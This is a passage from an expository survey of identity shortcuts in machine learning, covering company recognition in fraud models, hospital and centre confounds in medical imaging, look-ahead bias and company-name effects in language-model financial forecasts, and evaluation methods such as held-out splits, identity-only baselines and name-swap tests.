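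Those figures depend largely on a company's size and industry. An honest chipmaker may therefore receive a high score because its assets, inventories and debts resemble those of a chipmaker that once committed fraud. The model is using much the same information it would need to identify the honest company, even though it has not identified it. This would also explain why a few wrong labels had so much effect on Bao and colleagues' results, since a company's closest match in the training data is often its own accounts from a few years earlier.

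Size may still be a legitimate clue for some purposes. The label records SEC enforcement, so if the SEC pursues large companies more often, size will help to predict its cases. It would be much less useful to an investor looking for frauds that the SEC has missed. The Bochum researchers report that detection improved two- to threefold when they also took account of industry, company governance and signs of financial pressure, which suggests that the algorithms had lacked useful information.

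### Hospitals in X-rays

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe comes from *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on other images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

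Another network learned to tell the two training hospitals apart, correctly identifying 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The pneumonia label applied to about 34% of the Mount Sinai images and 1% of the NIH ones, so ranking images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would have given an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

These figures show that the hospital could be recognised and could help predict pneumonia, but not that the network used it. To test this, the researchers selected images so that the two hospitals differed only in how common pneumonia was, and varied the size of that difference. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the hospitals it had trained on. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the score on the training hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry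 over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital, because the experiment changed how strongly the hospital was linked to the disease.

The score on outside images was significantly lower in only three of the five comparisons between hospitals. The researchers acknowledged that they could not fully separate the hospital's influence from other differences between the collections.

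### Medical centres in tissue slides

Many newer medical systems start from a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on a huge collection of mostly unlabelled images. In pathology, such a model converts each small patch of a tissue slide into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the patch. A developer then trains a much smaller classifier on the embeddings. In the horse example, Lapuschkin and colleagues suggested that earlier training on many other pictures had kept the network from relying on the copyright tag. If broad training had the same effect in pathology, models would ignore which hospital prepared a slide.

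Training on unlabelled images has not reliably stopped models from learning differences between laboratories. Laboratories use different stains, tissue preparation and scanners, which affect the colour and texture of every slide. Without labels, nothing in the training marks these differences as less important than signs of disease.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types from five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. They then calculated a *robustness index*:

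R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre,

with both counts added up over all patches. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with an index of 1.2. Its predecessor Virchow scored 0.93. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, less than the older Phikon's 0.84, so a newer version was not always more robust.

The index measures the balance between the two kinds of information, not the amount of either. In this collection, two random patches share a cancer type as often as they share a centre, about 21% of the time, so a model that captured neither would also score about 1. Prediction accuracy gives a better idea of the amounts. Simple classifiers trained on the ten models' embeddings identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, and the cancer type with at most 83%.

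De Jong and colleagues also checked whether the centre caused mistakes. They classified each patch by the most common label among its nearest neighbours, and looked at cases where this confused breast cancer with colon cancer. All five centres had supplied slides of both cancers, so if the centre didn't matter, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours would have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. A logistic regression could in principle have given less weight to the centre, but it was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier often got wrong because of the centre.

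*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues gave 20 foundation models robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877, with none fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Correcting both slide colours and embeddings did not remove the loss of accuracy between centres. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) notes that many researchers still evaluate pathology models on slides from a single institution, which cannot reveal this problem.

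The strength of an identity signal also depends on how a model processes the data. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) compared two summaries of the same brain scans, which came from several sites. For each summary, it measured how far apart groups were relative to the variation within them. With a conventional summary of how activity in different brain regions varies together, this measure was 12.52 for diagnosis and 1.74 for site. With embeddings from the foundation model BrainLM, it was 0.15 for diagnosis and 717.35 for site. Switching to the newer method would have made the site much easier to recognise without adding any information to the data.

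### Recognising an entity and relying on it

All of these models could tell companies or hospitals apart without names, so deleting the name column would not have removed identity from the data. How far each model relied on identity is harder to establish. Accurate prediction of the centre from the embeddings shows that they contain information about it, but a classifier trained on them may give that information little weight.

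Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this for six pathology foundation models. They used four collections of skin, breast and lung slides, each from two medical centres, and trained classifiers to distinguish two diagnoses. They kept the number of training slides constant but varied how closely the diagnosis matched the centre. They measured this match with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). If each centre supplies half the slides, V is 0.5 when 75% of one centre's slides and 25% of the other's are malignant. In the test slides, the centre and the diagnosis were always unrelated.

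Accuracy fell as V rose in training, so the classifiers used the centre when it helped to predict the training labels. Two models, CONCH and KEEP, lost little accuracy on one of the breast cancer collections even when V was high, while most other combinations of model and collection became much worse. Both had learned from text as well as images. The researchers suggest this made the centre less prominent, but two models are little evidence for that.

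Carretero and colleagues then applied ComBat, a standard correction that removes differences between centres in the average and spread of each number in the embeddings. Overall performance across the levels of V improved in 14 of 48 combinations and declined in the other 34. The correction may also have removed information about the disease.

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar link across 20 models. Its measure of embedding robustness correlated closely with how much the classifiers built on those embeddings learned shortcuts. A strong centre signal is therefore a good warning that a classifier may learn shortcuts, but the effect in a particular hospital still depends on how closely diagnosis and centre coincide in the training data, which these experiments set artificially.

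The evidence from the fraud dispute is less certain. Walker's comparison relabelled a fraudulent company's earlier years as honest. Leaving those years out would have made the company new to the model, but when they are relabelled, a model that recognises the company may learn to rank it lower. The drop from 15 detections to nine may therefore overstate how many depended on recognising the company, even though the changed labels are closer to what an analyst would have known at the time.

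Relabelling also doesn't affect the honest companies, which make up almost all of the data. A model trained on ten clean years from a company may recognise that company in the eleventh and give it a low score. That would raise the AUC, and none of the published comparisons shows how much such recognition contributes to the corrected 0.7228.

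## Company names and what a language model remembers

The fraud and hospital models learned from labelled records which organisations went with which outcomes. A language model can use a company's name as evidence without labelled records. Its developers first train it to predict words in a huge collection of text, which may include years of news stories, analyst reports and online discussions about the company. If many of those texts describe a retailer's decline, the model learns to predict words about decline near the retailer's name. When an analyst later uses it to assess a new document about the retailer, the answer can depend on the older texts as well as the document.

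Much of the research on this problem comes from finance, where analysts test a forecasting method on past data before risking money on it. A language model has a *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training text ends. If analysts test the model on events before that date, it may recall the outcome rather than predict it, as with the retailer that went bankrupt in 2021.

### One headline, two effects

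*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) illustrates the problem with the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow". A model asked whether this is good or bad news for Google's share price should answer neither, because the headline only announces a date.

In the first scenario, the model's training text included reports that Google's earnings for that quarter were poor, so it labels the headline bad news. This is *look-ahead bias*, an error in a historical test that occurs when the model's training data includes later events. A simulated trader following the model would sell Google shares just before the bad results, which nobody could have known to do from the headline.

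In the second scenario, the model has no information about that quarter, but its training text described 2019 as a good year for Google, so it answers that the headline is good news. Glasserman and Lin call this the *distraction effect*, in which general knowledge of a company interferes with the model's reading of a text. That knowledge may date from before or after the headline, and it may help or hurt the prediction. Distraction can also affect news published after the knowledge cutoff, so it can remain a problem when a trader uses the model on today's headlines.

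Replacing "Google" with a meaningless word should prevent both errors, since the model then has only the announcement of a date to judge.

### A trading test with and without names

Glasserman and Lin measured the combined effect using GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Its training text ended in September 2021. They tested it on headlines from before that cutoff, starting in January 2015, and on headlines from after it, October 2021 to December 2022.

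They used two collections of headlines. One contained 129,431 headlines they gathered from the web about 6,723 companies with a median market value of $2.59 billion. The other contained 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about 678 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with a median market value of $56.74 billion.

For each headline, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether it was good or bad for the named company's share price in the short term. They scored "yes" (good) as 1, "no" (bad) as −1 and "unknown" as 0. A simulated strategy bought shares in companies with positive scores and sold short those with negative scores, meaning it sold borrowed shares to profit if the price fell. It put equal amounts into every company and held each position for about one trading day. The researchers ignored trading costs because they only wanted to compare two versions of the strategy.

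For the second version, a program anonymised the headlines by replacing the company's name, shortened forms of it, and the names of up to 20 of its products and services with "Blahblahblah". It changed 78% of the web headlines and 99% of the Thomson Reuters ones. The others did not mention the company directly.

The table shows average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if names had no effect.

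| Headlines | With names | Without names | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Web, after the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, after the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Before the cutoff, the anonymised headlines did better in both collections. Glasserman and Lin had expected the opposite, because the model could use company names to recall what happened next. They reason that look-ahead bias can only raise returns, so distraction must have lowered them by more than the bias raised them. A regression of returns on the scores showed the same pattern for the Thomson Reuters headlines. Before the cutoff, a score one point higher went with a return 15.7 basis points higher when the headline included the name, and 20.9 basis points higher when it did not.

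One of their examples shows how information about later events could hurt a model's predictions. Given a headline reporting that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 called it bad news for Allergan. With Allergan's name removed, the model called the headline good news. Allergan's shares rose 6% in the next trading period, but the deal collapsed six months later and the shares fell 15%. The researchers suggest that the model had information about the collapse, which would have misled someone trading on the next day's price.

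They also describe GPT-3.5 as overconfident about familiar companies. For web headlines before the cutoff, the original strategy lost an average of 242 basis points when the answer was wrong with the company name and neutral without it. The anonymised strategy lost only 97 when the answer was neutral with the name and wrong without it. This comparison may be unreliable. When the answer was right with the name and wrong without it, the two strategies should have held opposite positions, so the original strategy's gain should equal the anonymised strategy's loss. The published figures are a gain of 278 basis points and a loss of 4. The "wrong" anonymous answers therefore probably include many neutral ones, which lose nothing and would make the 97 too low.

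The effect of company size is better evidence of distraction. After the cutoff, the companies GPT-3.5 recommended buying had an average market value of $46 billion, and those it recommended shorting averaged $70 billion, compared with $32 billion for other companies in the news. Look-ahead bias cannot explain this difference. The researchers think GPT-3.5 was more likely to give a definite answer about companies it had more information on, although headlines about large companies may also contain more definite news.

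The size of the look-ahead bias is unclear because the comparison measures only the net effect of names. Let L be the gain from look-ahead bias and D the effect of distraction, both in basis points a day. For the Thomson Reuters headlines before the cutoff, L + D = 10.74 − 13.84 = −3.10. After the cutoff L is zero, so D = 6.07 − 12.23 = −6.16. If D was the same in both periods, L was about 3 basis points a day. The same calculation for the web headlines gives L = −11, which contradicts the assumption that look-ahead bias cannot lower returns. Either distraction differed between the periods, or the 314 trading days after the cutoff are too few to estimate D reliably.

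### Preferences without any news

In the trading test, GPT-3.5 always had a headline to judge. *Buy Tesla, Sell Ford* (Chuang and Yang, 2022) had earlier tested the effect of a company's name without any news. It used BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and FinBERT, a version trained on annual reports, analyst reports and transcripts of earnings calls. Each model received sentences such as "We should ___ the Tesla stock", each naming one of 2,653 large US companies. Chuang and Yang compared the probabilities of "buy" and "sell" in the gap.

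FinBERT gave "buy" an average share of more than 90%. That average may reflect the sentence more than the companies, since analysts may write "we should buy" more often than "we should sell". Differences between companies are more informative because the rest of the sentence stays the same. Banks and other financial companies scored about 0.9 percentage points below the rest in BERT and 0.8 points below in FinBERT, differences that are statistically significant but small. The paper's title comes from another sentence, about where a company's share price is going, which FinBERT completed with "increase" for Tesla and "decrease" for Ford.

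*Removing Non-Stationary Knowledge From Pre-Trained Language Models for Entity-Level Sentiment Classification* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment, in which the two models filled in the blank in "Tesla is a ___ company" and in the same sentence about Ford. FinBERT's likely words included opinions, such as "great" for Tesla and "dangerous" for Ford. Both models also suggested "private" for Tesla, which is outdated because its shares have traded publicly since 2010. An outdated fact can mislead a model even if the model favors neither company.

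These are small models by current standards, but newer ones have preferences too. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) tested six large language models, including Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. In four, preference differed significantly between the most and least favoured industries, and most of the models preferred larger companies.

### The same text with and without a name

A preference matters in practice if it changes how the model reads a real document. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) tested this with descriptions of business results that companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange published between 2019 and 2023. Seven models rated each text from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the instruction and once without. The company-specific bias was defined as the score with the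 name minus the score without it.

The table shows how often the score changed, calculated from the researchers' counts. Nearly all the changes were of one point.

| Model | Texts with both scores | Higher with the name | Lower with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10,249 | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10,241 | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10,240 | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10,249 | 7.3% | 4.2% |
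| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9,950 | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10,192 | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1,876 | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Nakagawa and colleagues summarise this as a bias in 10–20% of cases, but GPT-3.5-turbo showed it in a third. Qwen2-7B's low figure is hard to compare with the others because the model gave two valid scores for so few texts.

Adding the company name usually raised GPT-4o's score and lowered Claude 3 Haiku's. Companies whose GPT-4o scores rose tended to have better recent share performance than those whose scores fell. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the reverse pattern. A company's reputation in the training text can't fully explain these results unless the models learned very different reputations for the same companies.

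Some of the changes may have nothing to do with the company. Apart from the name, the two instructions also differed slightly in wording, and a model close to the boundary between two scores may switch for trivial reasons. The texts could also reveal the company. The researchers' sample text, from Nissan, mentions "the Nissan Group", so leaving the name out of the instruction may not always have made the text anonymous, which would hide part of the effect.

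The researchers also checked whether companies with raised scores later had better share returns than those with lowered scores. They made 28 comparisons, covering seven models over four periods. Three were significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance alone would produce, so there is little reason to think the changed scores contained useful information about future returns.

### Asking for remembered figures

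A direct way to test what a model remembers is to ask it for past figures without giving it any information to derive them from. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, did this with GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023. A typical question was what the S&P 500 closed at on a certain date. In another test, they gave the model all the front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal*, about nine on average, and asked it to name the date.

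| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Average error, US inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Average error, US GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.66 points |
| Average error, S&P 500 daily close | 0.61% | 16.70% |
| Exact date of headlines correct | 47.0% | 7.9% |

The S&P 500 error grew so much partly because the index moved far from the last values in the training text. In another version, Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied the two previous closing values. The average error was then 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.63% after it, because yesterday's value is a good guess for today's. But GPT-4o got the direction of change right on 81% of days before the cutoff and only 57% after it. Measuring only the size of the error would have missed most of that difference.

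The model also recalled share prices of individual companies, more clearly for prominent companies and recent periods. Look-ahead bias can therefore vary within a single test. A strategy may seem to work best on famous companies because the model's training data included the most text about what happened to them.

Many researchers try to prevent this by telling the model to ignore later knowledge. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right in 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% after. If the instruction had worked, accuracy should have fallen after 2010. After the model's real training cutoff, it was right in two of five quarters (40%), which is too small a sample to say much about its forecasting skill.

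Even a fall in accuracy after 2010 would not have proved that the instruction worked, because the model might have responded to it by making worse forecasts while the later figures remained in its weights. The researchers argue more generally that a forecast can be correct because the model reasoned well or because it recalled the outcome, and that one cannot tell which from the forecast alone. To measure skill, one would need the answer the same model would have given if its training text had ended on the forecast date.

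They call a task *future-invariant* if that hypothetical model would give the same answer as the real one. Copying a revenue figure out of a 2007 report is usually future-invariant. Judging whether a 2007 article on the housing market is optimistic may not be, because the real model's training text also describes the crash of 2008.

Recalled figures can also affect developers who never ask the language model for a forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used a model to convert sentences into embeddings. Each sentence introduced an economic figure for a certain date but stopped before the number. A regression on the embeddings could partly predict inflation and unemployment. A classifier trained on a language model's embeddings may therefore inherit its memory, much as the pathology classifiers inherited information about medical centres.

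Economists disagree about how serious the problem is. *Large Language Models* (2024), which proposes a statistical framework for using such models in economics, treats leaked training data as manageable if researchers choose their model and study design carefully. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that checking whether a model was trained on the test documents is not enough, because training on other texts about later events can change how it processes a document it was never trained on. A model whose training text ends before the test period would largely address both concerns.

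### Events that nobody could have foreseen

Recalling a number on request does not show that the model uses it in a forecast. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for signs of later events in the forecasts themselves. They divide an outcome into two parts:

Y = μ + ε,

where μ is the best forecast from the information available at the time and ε is the part that nobody could have predicted. An honest forecast cannot be correlated with ε. If a model's forecasts are, it has used later information.

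Nobody can observe ε, so the researchers chose events for which μ should contain almost nothing. They gave a language model transcripts of companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to list each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19" did not yet exist, but it appeared in 6.8% of the answers. In one example, Meta's Llama 2-70B listed the COVID-19 pandemic as a risk when given a September 2019 call by the video company Zoom.

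Look-ahead bias is easy to detect when a model uses rarer words, but its answers can also reflect later events without naming them. References to a pandemic or disease outbreak were 3.6 times as common in answers about 2020 risks as in answers about 2019 risks. When the researchers added references to supply chains, the total was 35% higher. A single mention of supply chains wouldn't prove look-ahead bias, because companies also discussed them before the pandemic and an analyst in 2019 could have named the same risk.

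The second test used US House of Representatives elections won by margins of 0.5% to 2%. The model had to predict each winner from the candidates' biographies. Sarkar and Vafa assume that such close results are unpredictable beforehand, so a forecaster who doesn't already know the results should be right about half the time. The model was right 70–80% of the time.

Of the two tests, the election test is the closer parallel to a company name that reveals a later bankruptcy. Recognising the candidate and recalling the result helps the model predict a close election, although recalling which party did well that year could also help. To mention COVID-19, the model only needs to work out that the question concerns 2020.

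Both tests can prove look-ahead bias but cannot rule it out, since a model may use later information without an obvious sign. Sarkar and Vafa also found that telling the model not to use future information did not eliminate the leaks. They add that an early cutoff may not be enough if people chose the training text with hindsight. For example, a collection of old news about only the companies that still exist today leaves out those that failed, even though it contains no later articles.

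### Linking recall to forecasts

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) combines the two approaches. Gao, Jiang and Yan measure what a model recalls about a company on a certain date, then check whether its forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger. They first circulated the test in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026.

The recall question contains only the company's name, its stock-market code and a date. The model must say whether the share price went up or down that day, or answer "unknown". The researchers read off the probability of each answer and define *lookahead propensity* as

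LAP = P(up) + P(down).

Kodak announced on 28 July 2020 that it would receive a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

A high LAP shows that the model gives a definite answer, which may still be a guess. Two results suggest that the model recalls some of the answers. The average LAP fell almost to zero for dates after the model's cutoff in December 2023. Before the cutoff, P(up) − P(down) predicted the actual returns only where LAP was high.

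The main test is a regression:

return = a + b·F + c·LAP + d·(F × LAP) + error,

where F is the model's forecast from a news headline. If d is positive, the forecast predicts returns better for companies and dates that the model recalls. Before the cutoff, a one-step increase in the forecast went with a next-day return 0.21% higher on average. When LAP was one standard deviation higher, the link was stronger by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. The researchers repeated the test with earnings calls, using them to forecast companies' investment spending two quarters later. There the same increase in LAP strengthened the link by about 12%.

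An alternative explanation is that dramatic news both attracts more coverage, which raises LAP, and makes the next day's return easier to predict. Kodak's loan would be an example. If look-ahead bias were the cause, the interaction should disappear after the cutoff, and Gao and colleagues found no significant interaction in 2024. But LAP was close to zero for nearly all of those dates, which left little variation from which to estimate d and weakens this evidence for look-ahead bias.

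The test also needs access to the model's word probabilities, but not to its training text. The 2026 revision still uses Llama-3.3-70B, so its figures don't show how strong the effect is in models released in 2026. Newer models usually have later cutoffs, so their training text covers more of the period in any historical test.

### Memory, opinion and background

Suppose a model rates the sentence "Sales rose 3% this quarter" as 3 out of 5, then raises the score to 4 when told which supermarket chain the sentence is about. The model may have seen reports that the chain's shares jumped the next day. It may have seen years of praise for the chain in its training text, and so rate any news about it more highly. Or it may have learned that sales in the chain's market usually grow by 1% a quarter, which makes 3% a good result. The score rises by one point in all three cases, so the measure that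 Nakagawa and colleagues used cannot distinguish them.

Like the remembered bankruptcy, the recalled share price doesn't help with a real forecast. The favourable opinion can persist after the cutoff and will push the score up whether the news is good or bad. A competent analyst would want to use the knowledge of normal growth, which stays useful until the market changes.

Different tests isolate different causes of a company name's effect on predictions. Gao and colleagues asked for the outcome without supplying any document, which reveals recall. Chuang and Yang's test, which asked for a preference without supplying any news, reveals something closer to opinion, although the preference may have a sound basis. If the name provides useful background, including it should improve accuracy on events after the training cutoff, where recall of the outcome cannot help.

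After GPT-3.5's training cutoff, the short-selling half of Glasserman and Lin's strategy earned 23 basis points a day on web headlines with company names and 10 without, a borderline result (p = 0.075). They suggest that names helped because shares in some small companies are hard to borrow. Fewer traders can short these shares, so their prices react less to bad news, and the model may have learned which companies this applies to.

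A live test rules out recall of the outcome, because the correct answer cannot be in the training text. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates language models on economic indicators in real time, before the official figures appear. A model's forecasts can still reflect opinions and background knowledge about the country or company from its training text. Separating the effect of opinions from that of background knowledge requires comparing forecasts made with and without the name against what later happens.

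## Tests that reveal an identity shortcut

Without knowing how its model for predicting defaults works, a bank can check whether the model relies on recognising companies. It can test the model on companies that were absent from the training data, measure how well the name alone predicts default, change the name on a record and see whether the prediction changes, or reassign the labels so that the model can predict them only by recognising the company. Developers can also examine the model's internal calculations, but that evidence is easier to misread.

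### Testing on entities the model has not seen

In an entity-held-out split, all of a company's records go either into the training set or into the test set. The developer trains and scores the same type of model on this split and on a random split. A much lower score on held-out companies suggests that part of the random-split score came from having the same companies in the training set.

In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) ran this comparison on models that classify news articles as reliable or unreliable. They used the 2018 edition of NELA, a collection of articles taken directly from news sites. Each article's label was its outlet's rating from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and the researchers balanced the labels so that guessing would give 50% accuracy. One model was a logistic regression on the words of the title. The other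 was RoBERTa, a neural language model that they trained further for this task.

| Model and input | Random split | Held-out outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% |

On the random split, a model can classify every article correctly by recognising its outlet, because each article takes its outlet's label. The researchers give the example of a *Daily Mail* report that Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The story was reliable and closely resembled reports from highly rated sites, but it was labelled "unreliable" because of the newspaper's rating. A list of ratings would be enough to classify known outlets this way. The practical task is to judge outlets that are not on the list, so the score on held-out outlets is the relevant one.

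That score was unstable. The accuracy of RoBERTa with title and article ranged from below 60% to above 90% across five random splits of the outlets, so a single split could have made the model look nearly useless or nearly as good as before.

The drop may also have another cause, because the two splits tested the models on different articles and the held-out outlets may have been harder to classify. A cleaner comparison keeps the test records fixed. Suppose the bank sets aside some records from 200 companies as its test set. It trains one model on 10,000 records that include the other records of those 200 companies, and a second model on 10,000 records from other companies only. Because both models are tested on the same records, a difference between their scores shows how much it helped to train on the companies in the test set.

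To explain why some held-out outlets were harder to classify, Zhou and colleagues compared each one's distance from the nearest training outlet with the same label and the nearest with the opposite label. The outlets that RoBERTa classified best were relatively closer to outlets with the same label. But the distances were based on RoBERTa's own internal representations of the articles, which also determine its answers, so a misclassified outlet would tend to appear close to the wrong group anyway. Their check on dates is more useful. Models trained on articles from 2018 showed no clear decline in performance over the twelve months of 2019, so splitting the data by date alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

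Performance drops similarly on financial texts. *Shortcut Learning in Financial Text Mining* (Caron, 2022) tested four language models on sentiment classification, and the error rate rose by as much as 29.7% when the training and test sets shared no entities.

A good score on held-out entities does not rule out an identity shortcut either. Two subsidiaries of one group may use the same auditor and report template, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, both sets contain clues to the group's identity. A language model may also have been pretrained on text about the held-out company before the bank trained it on loans, and splitting the bank's records does not undo that earlier training.

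### Whether the lower score is too low

Medical researchers have argued about which split gives the right answer. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) examines models that predict medical conditions from phones and wearable sensors, where each person supplies many recordings. In one hypothetical example, a model diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. With ten recordings of each person, split randomly between training and testing, the model is always right, because only one person walks at 0.4 metres per second and that person is healthy. If the people in the test are excluded from training, the model misjudges the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and accuracy is about 50%.

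The researchers also simulated recordings in which each feature had the value

y = aβ + bu + cv + dε.

Here β is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is a lasting trait specific to the person, v varies from one recording to the next, and ε is variation common to the whole population. The constants a to d set the size of each term. With few people, increasing b sharply raised the error on held-out people but did not raise the error on a random split, because the training data included nearly everyone's traits. When the researchers tested the same models on ten new simulated people, the error was close to the held-out error and far higher than the random-split error.

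A review of 62 published studies found that 28 used random splits. Among the 47 studies with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for those that used random splits and 13.0% for those that tested on people held out of training. The studies covered different conditions and devices, so the type of split may not account for the whole difference.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) continued the argument, with sections by two reviewers and a reply from Saeb's team. One reviewer, Max Little, objected that standard theory requires training and test records to come from the same distribution. In recordings of Parkinson's patients' voices, he found a feature whose distribution for each person differed from its distribution for everyone else, so holding out a person always broke this assumption. Successive recordings from the same person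 were hardly correlated (0.06 on average), so he saw no dependence between records that would rule out a random split.

Little added that holding people out of training may remove part of the pattern the model needs to learn, and that scores vary widely when a study has few people. Holding people out also doesn't remove other misleading clues. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can score well on new people by detecting age. Little suggested running both splits, treating an unexpected difference between their scores as a warning, and fixing its cause.

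Saeb's team replied in the same exchange that a random split on a small group would let a model diagnose Parkinson's from the length of people's noses. For diagnosis, their argument is stronger because the mismatch that Little describes is part of the task. A new patient's voice will also differ from every voice in the training data.

His point about small samples still holds, and an experiment by Saeb and colleagues supports it. They used smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. When they tested the model on people it hadn't trained on, its error was 27% after training on one person and about 7% after training on 29. With a random split, the error was about 2% regardless of the number of people. A developer who holds out half of a small data set may therefore underestimate how well the model will perform once it trains on all of it.

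Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, argued that the data should be split according to the model's intended use, and that a test set should contain 10% to 20% of the data rather than a single case. A bank that screens new applicants should test its model on companies left out of the training data. If the bank monitors existing borrowers, the model may use their history, so it should be trained on earlier records and tested on later ones. A random split suits neither purpose, because it lets a model learn from a company's 2024 records and then "predict" its 2022 outcome.

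Some researchers report both scores. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation* used three blood samples from each of 24 minipigs to predict survival. It treats the random-split score as too high and the held-out score as too low. The two scores then give a range for the model's performance, which is useful only if they are close together. A range of 60% to 95% may not show whether the model is poor or excellent.

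### Predicting from identity alone

An identity-only baseline uses only the identity feature. For the bank, it could be a table of each company's default rate in the training records, with the overall rate for any company not listed. If the full model is right 91% of the time on a random split and the table is right 90% of the time, the model's score is little evidence that it can interpret accounts. The ranking of X-rays by hospital alone to predict pneumonia was such a baseline.

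*Whose Side Are You On?* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra, 2025) tested how well language models classify political content as liberal, neutral or conservative. It used both news articles rated by people at AllSides and Ad Fontes, two organisations that assess political slant in the media, and YouTube videos. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when given no labelled examples.

| Collection | Title only | Source only | Title and source |
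|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides articles | 50% | 88% | 74% |
| Ad Fontes articles | 69% | 80% | 78% |
| YouTube videos | 64% | 63% | 64% |

On the AllSides articles, adding the title to the outlet's name made GPT-4o less accurate. The researchers observed that outlet and label were highly correlated in this test set. Articles from Fox, for instance, were almost always labelled conservative. A model can therefore score well on this set without reading the articles. The YouTube collection includes many small channels that GPT-4o probably had little information about, which would explain why their names were less useful.

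GPT-4o's information about the outlets came only from its earlier training, but a baseline can also learn about them from labelled records. A small neural network trained on the AllSides labels reached 69% from the source and 43% from the title. RoBERTa, trained on the same labels, reached only 48% from the source. An identity-only baseline may score low simply because the model learns poorly, so developers should try more than one type of model.

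A strong identity-only baseline shows that identity predicts the label, but this may be because identity reflects a real and lasting trait. The baseline also doesn't show that the full model ignores the content. In the two-company example, the model with both features had learned to use the accounts, yet it was no more accurate on known companies than a model that used only the name.

A weak baseline also doesn't show that a random split is safe. Everyone in the activity recordings did the same six activities, so knowing who someone was would have helped little in predicting what they were doing. The random split still lowered the error, presumably because the model had learned how each person walks and sits.

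Records whose correct label differs from the entity's usual one are more informative about how the full model behaves. Haroon and colleagues found 21 liberal or neutral videos from conservative sources in the YouTube test set. GPT-4o classified 45% of them correctly from the title alone and none when it was also given the source. On 40 neutral or conservative videos from liberal sources, its accuracy was 63% from the title alone and 66% with the source added. The source overrode the title in the first group but not in the second, although both groups are small.

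### Changing only the name

A swap test leaves the rest of a record unchanged and replaces its name. Let f(x, a) be the model's prediction for record x with its real name a, and f(x, b) the prediction with another name b. Over n records, the average change is

D = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ, bᵢ) − f(xᵢ, aᵢ)],

and the average size of the change is

A = (1/n) Σ |f(xᵢ, bᵢ) − f(xᵢ, aᵢ)|.

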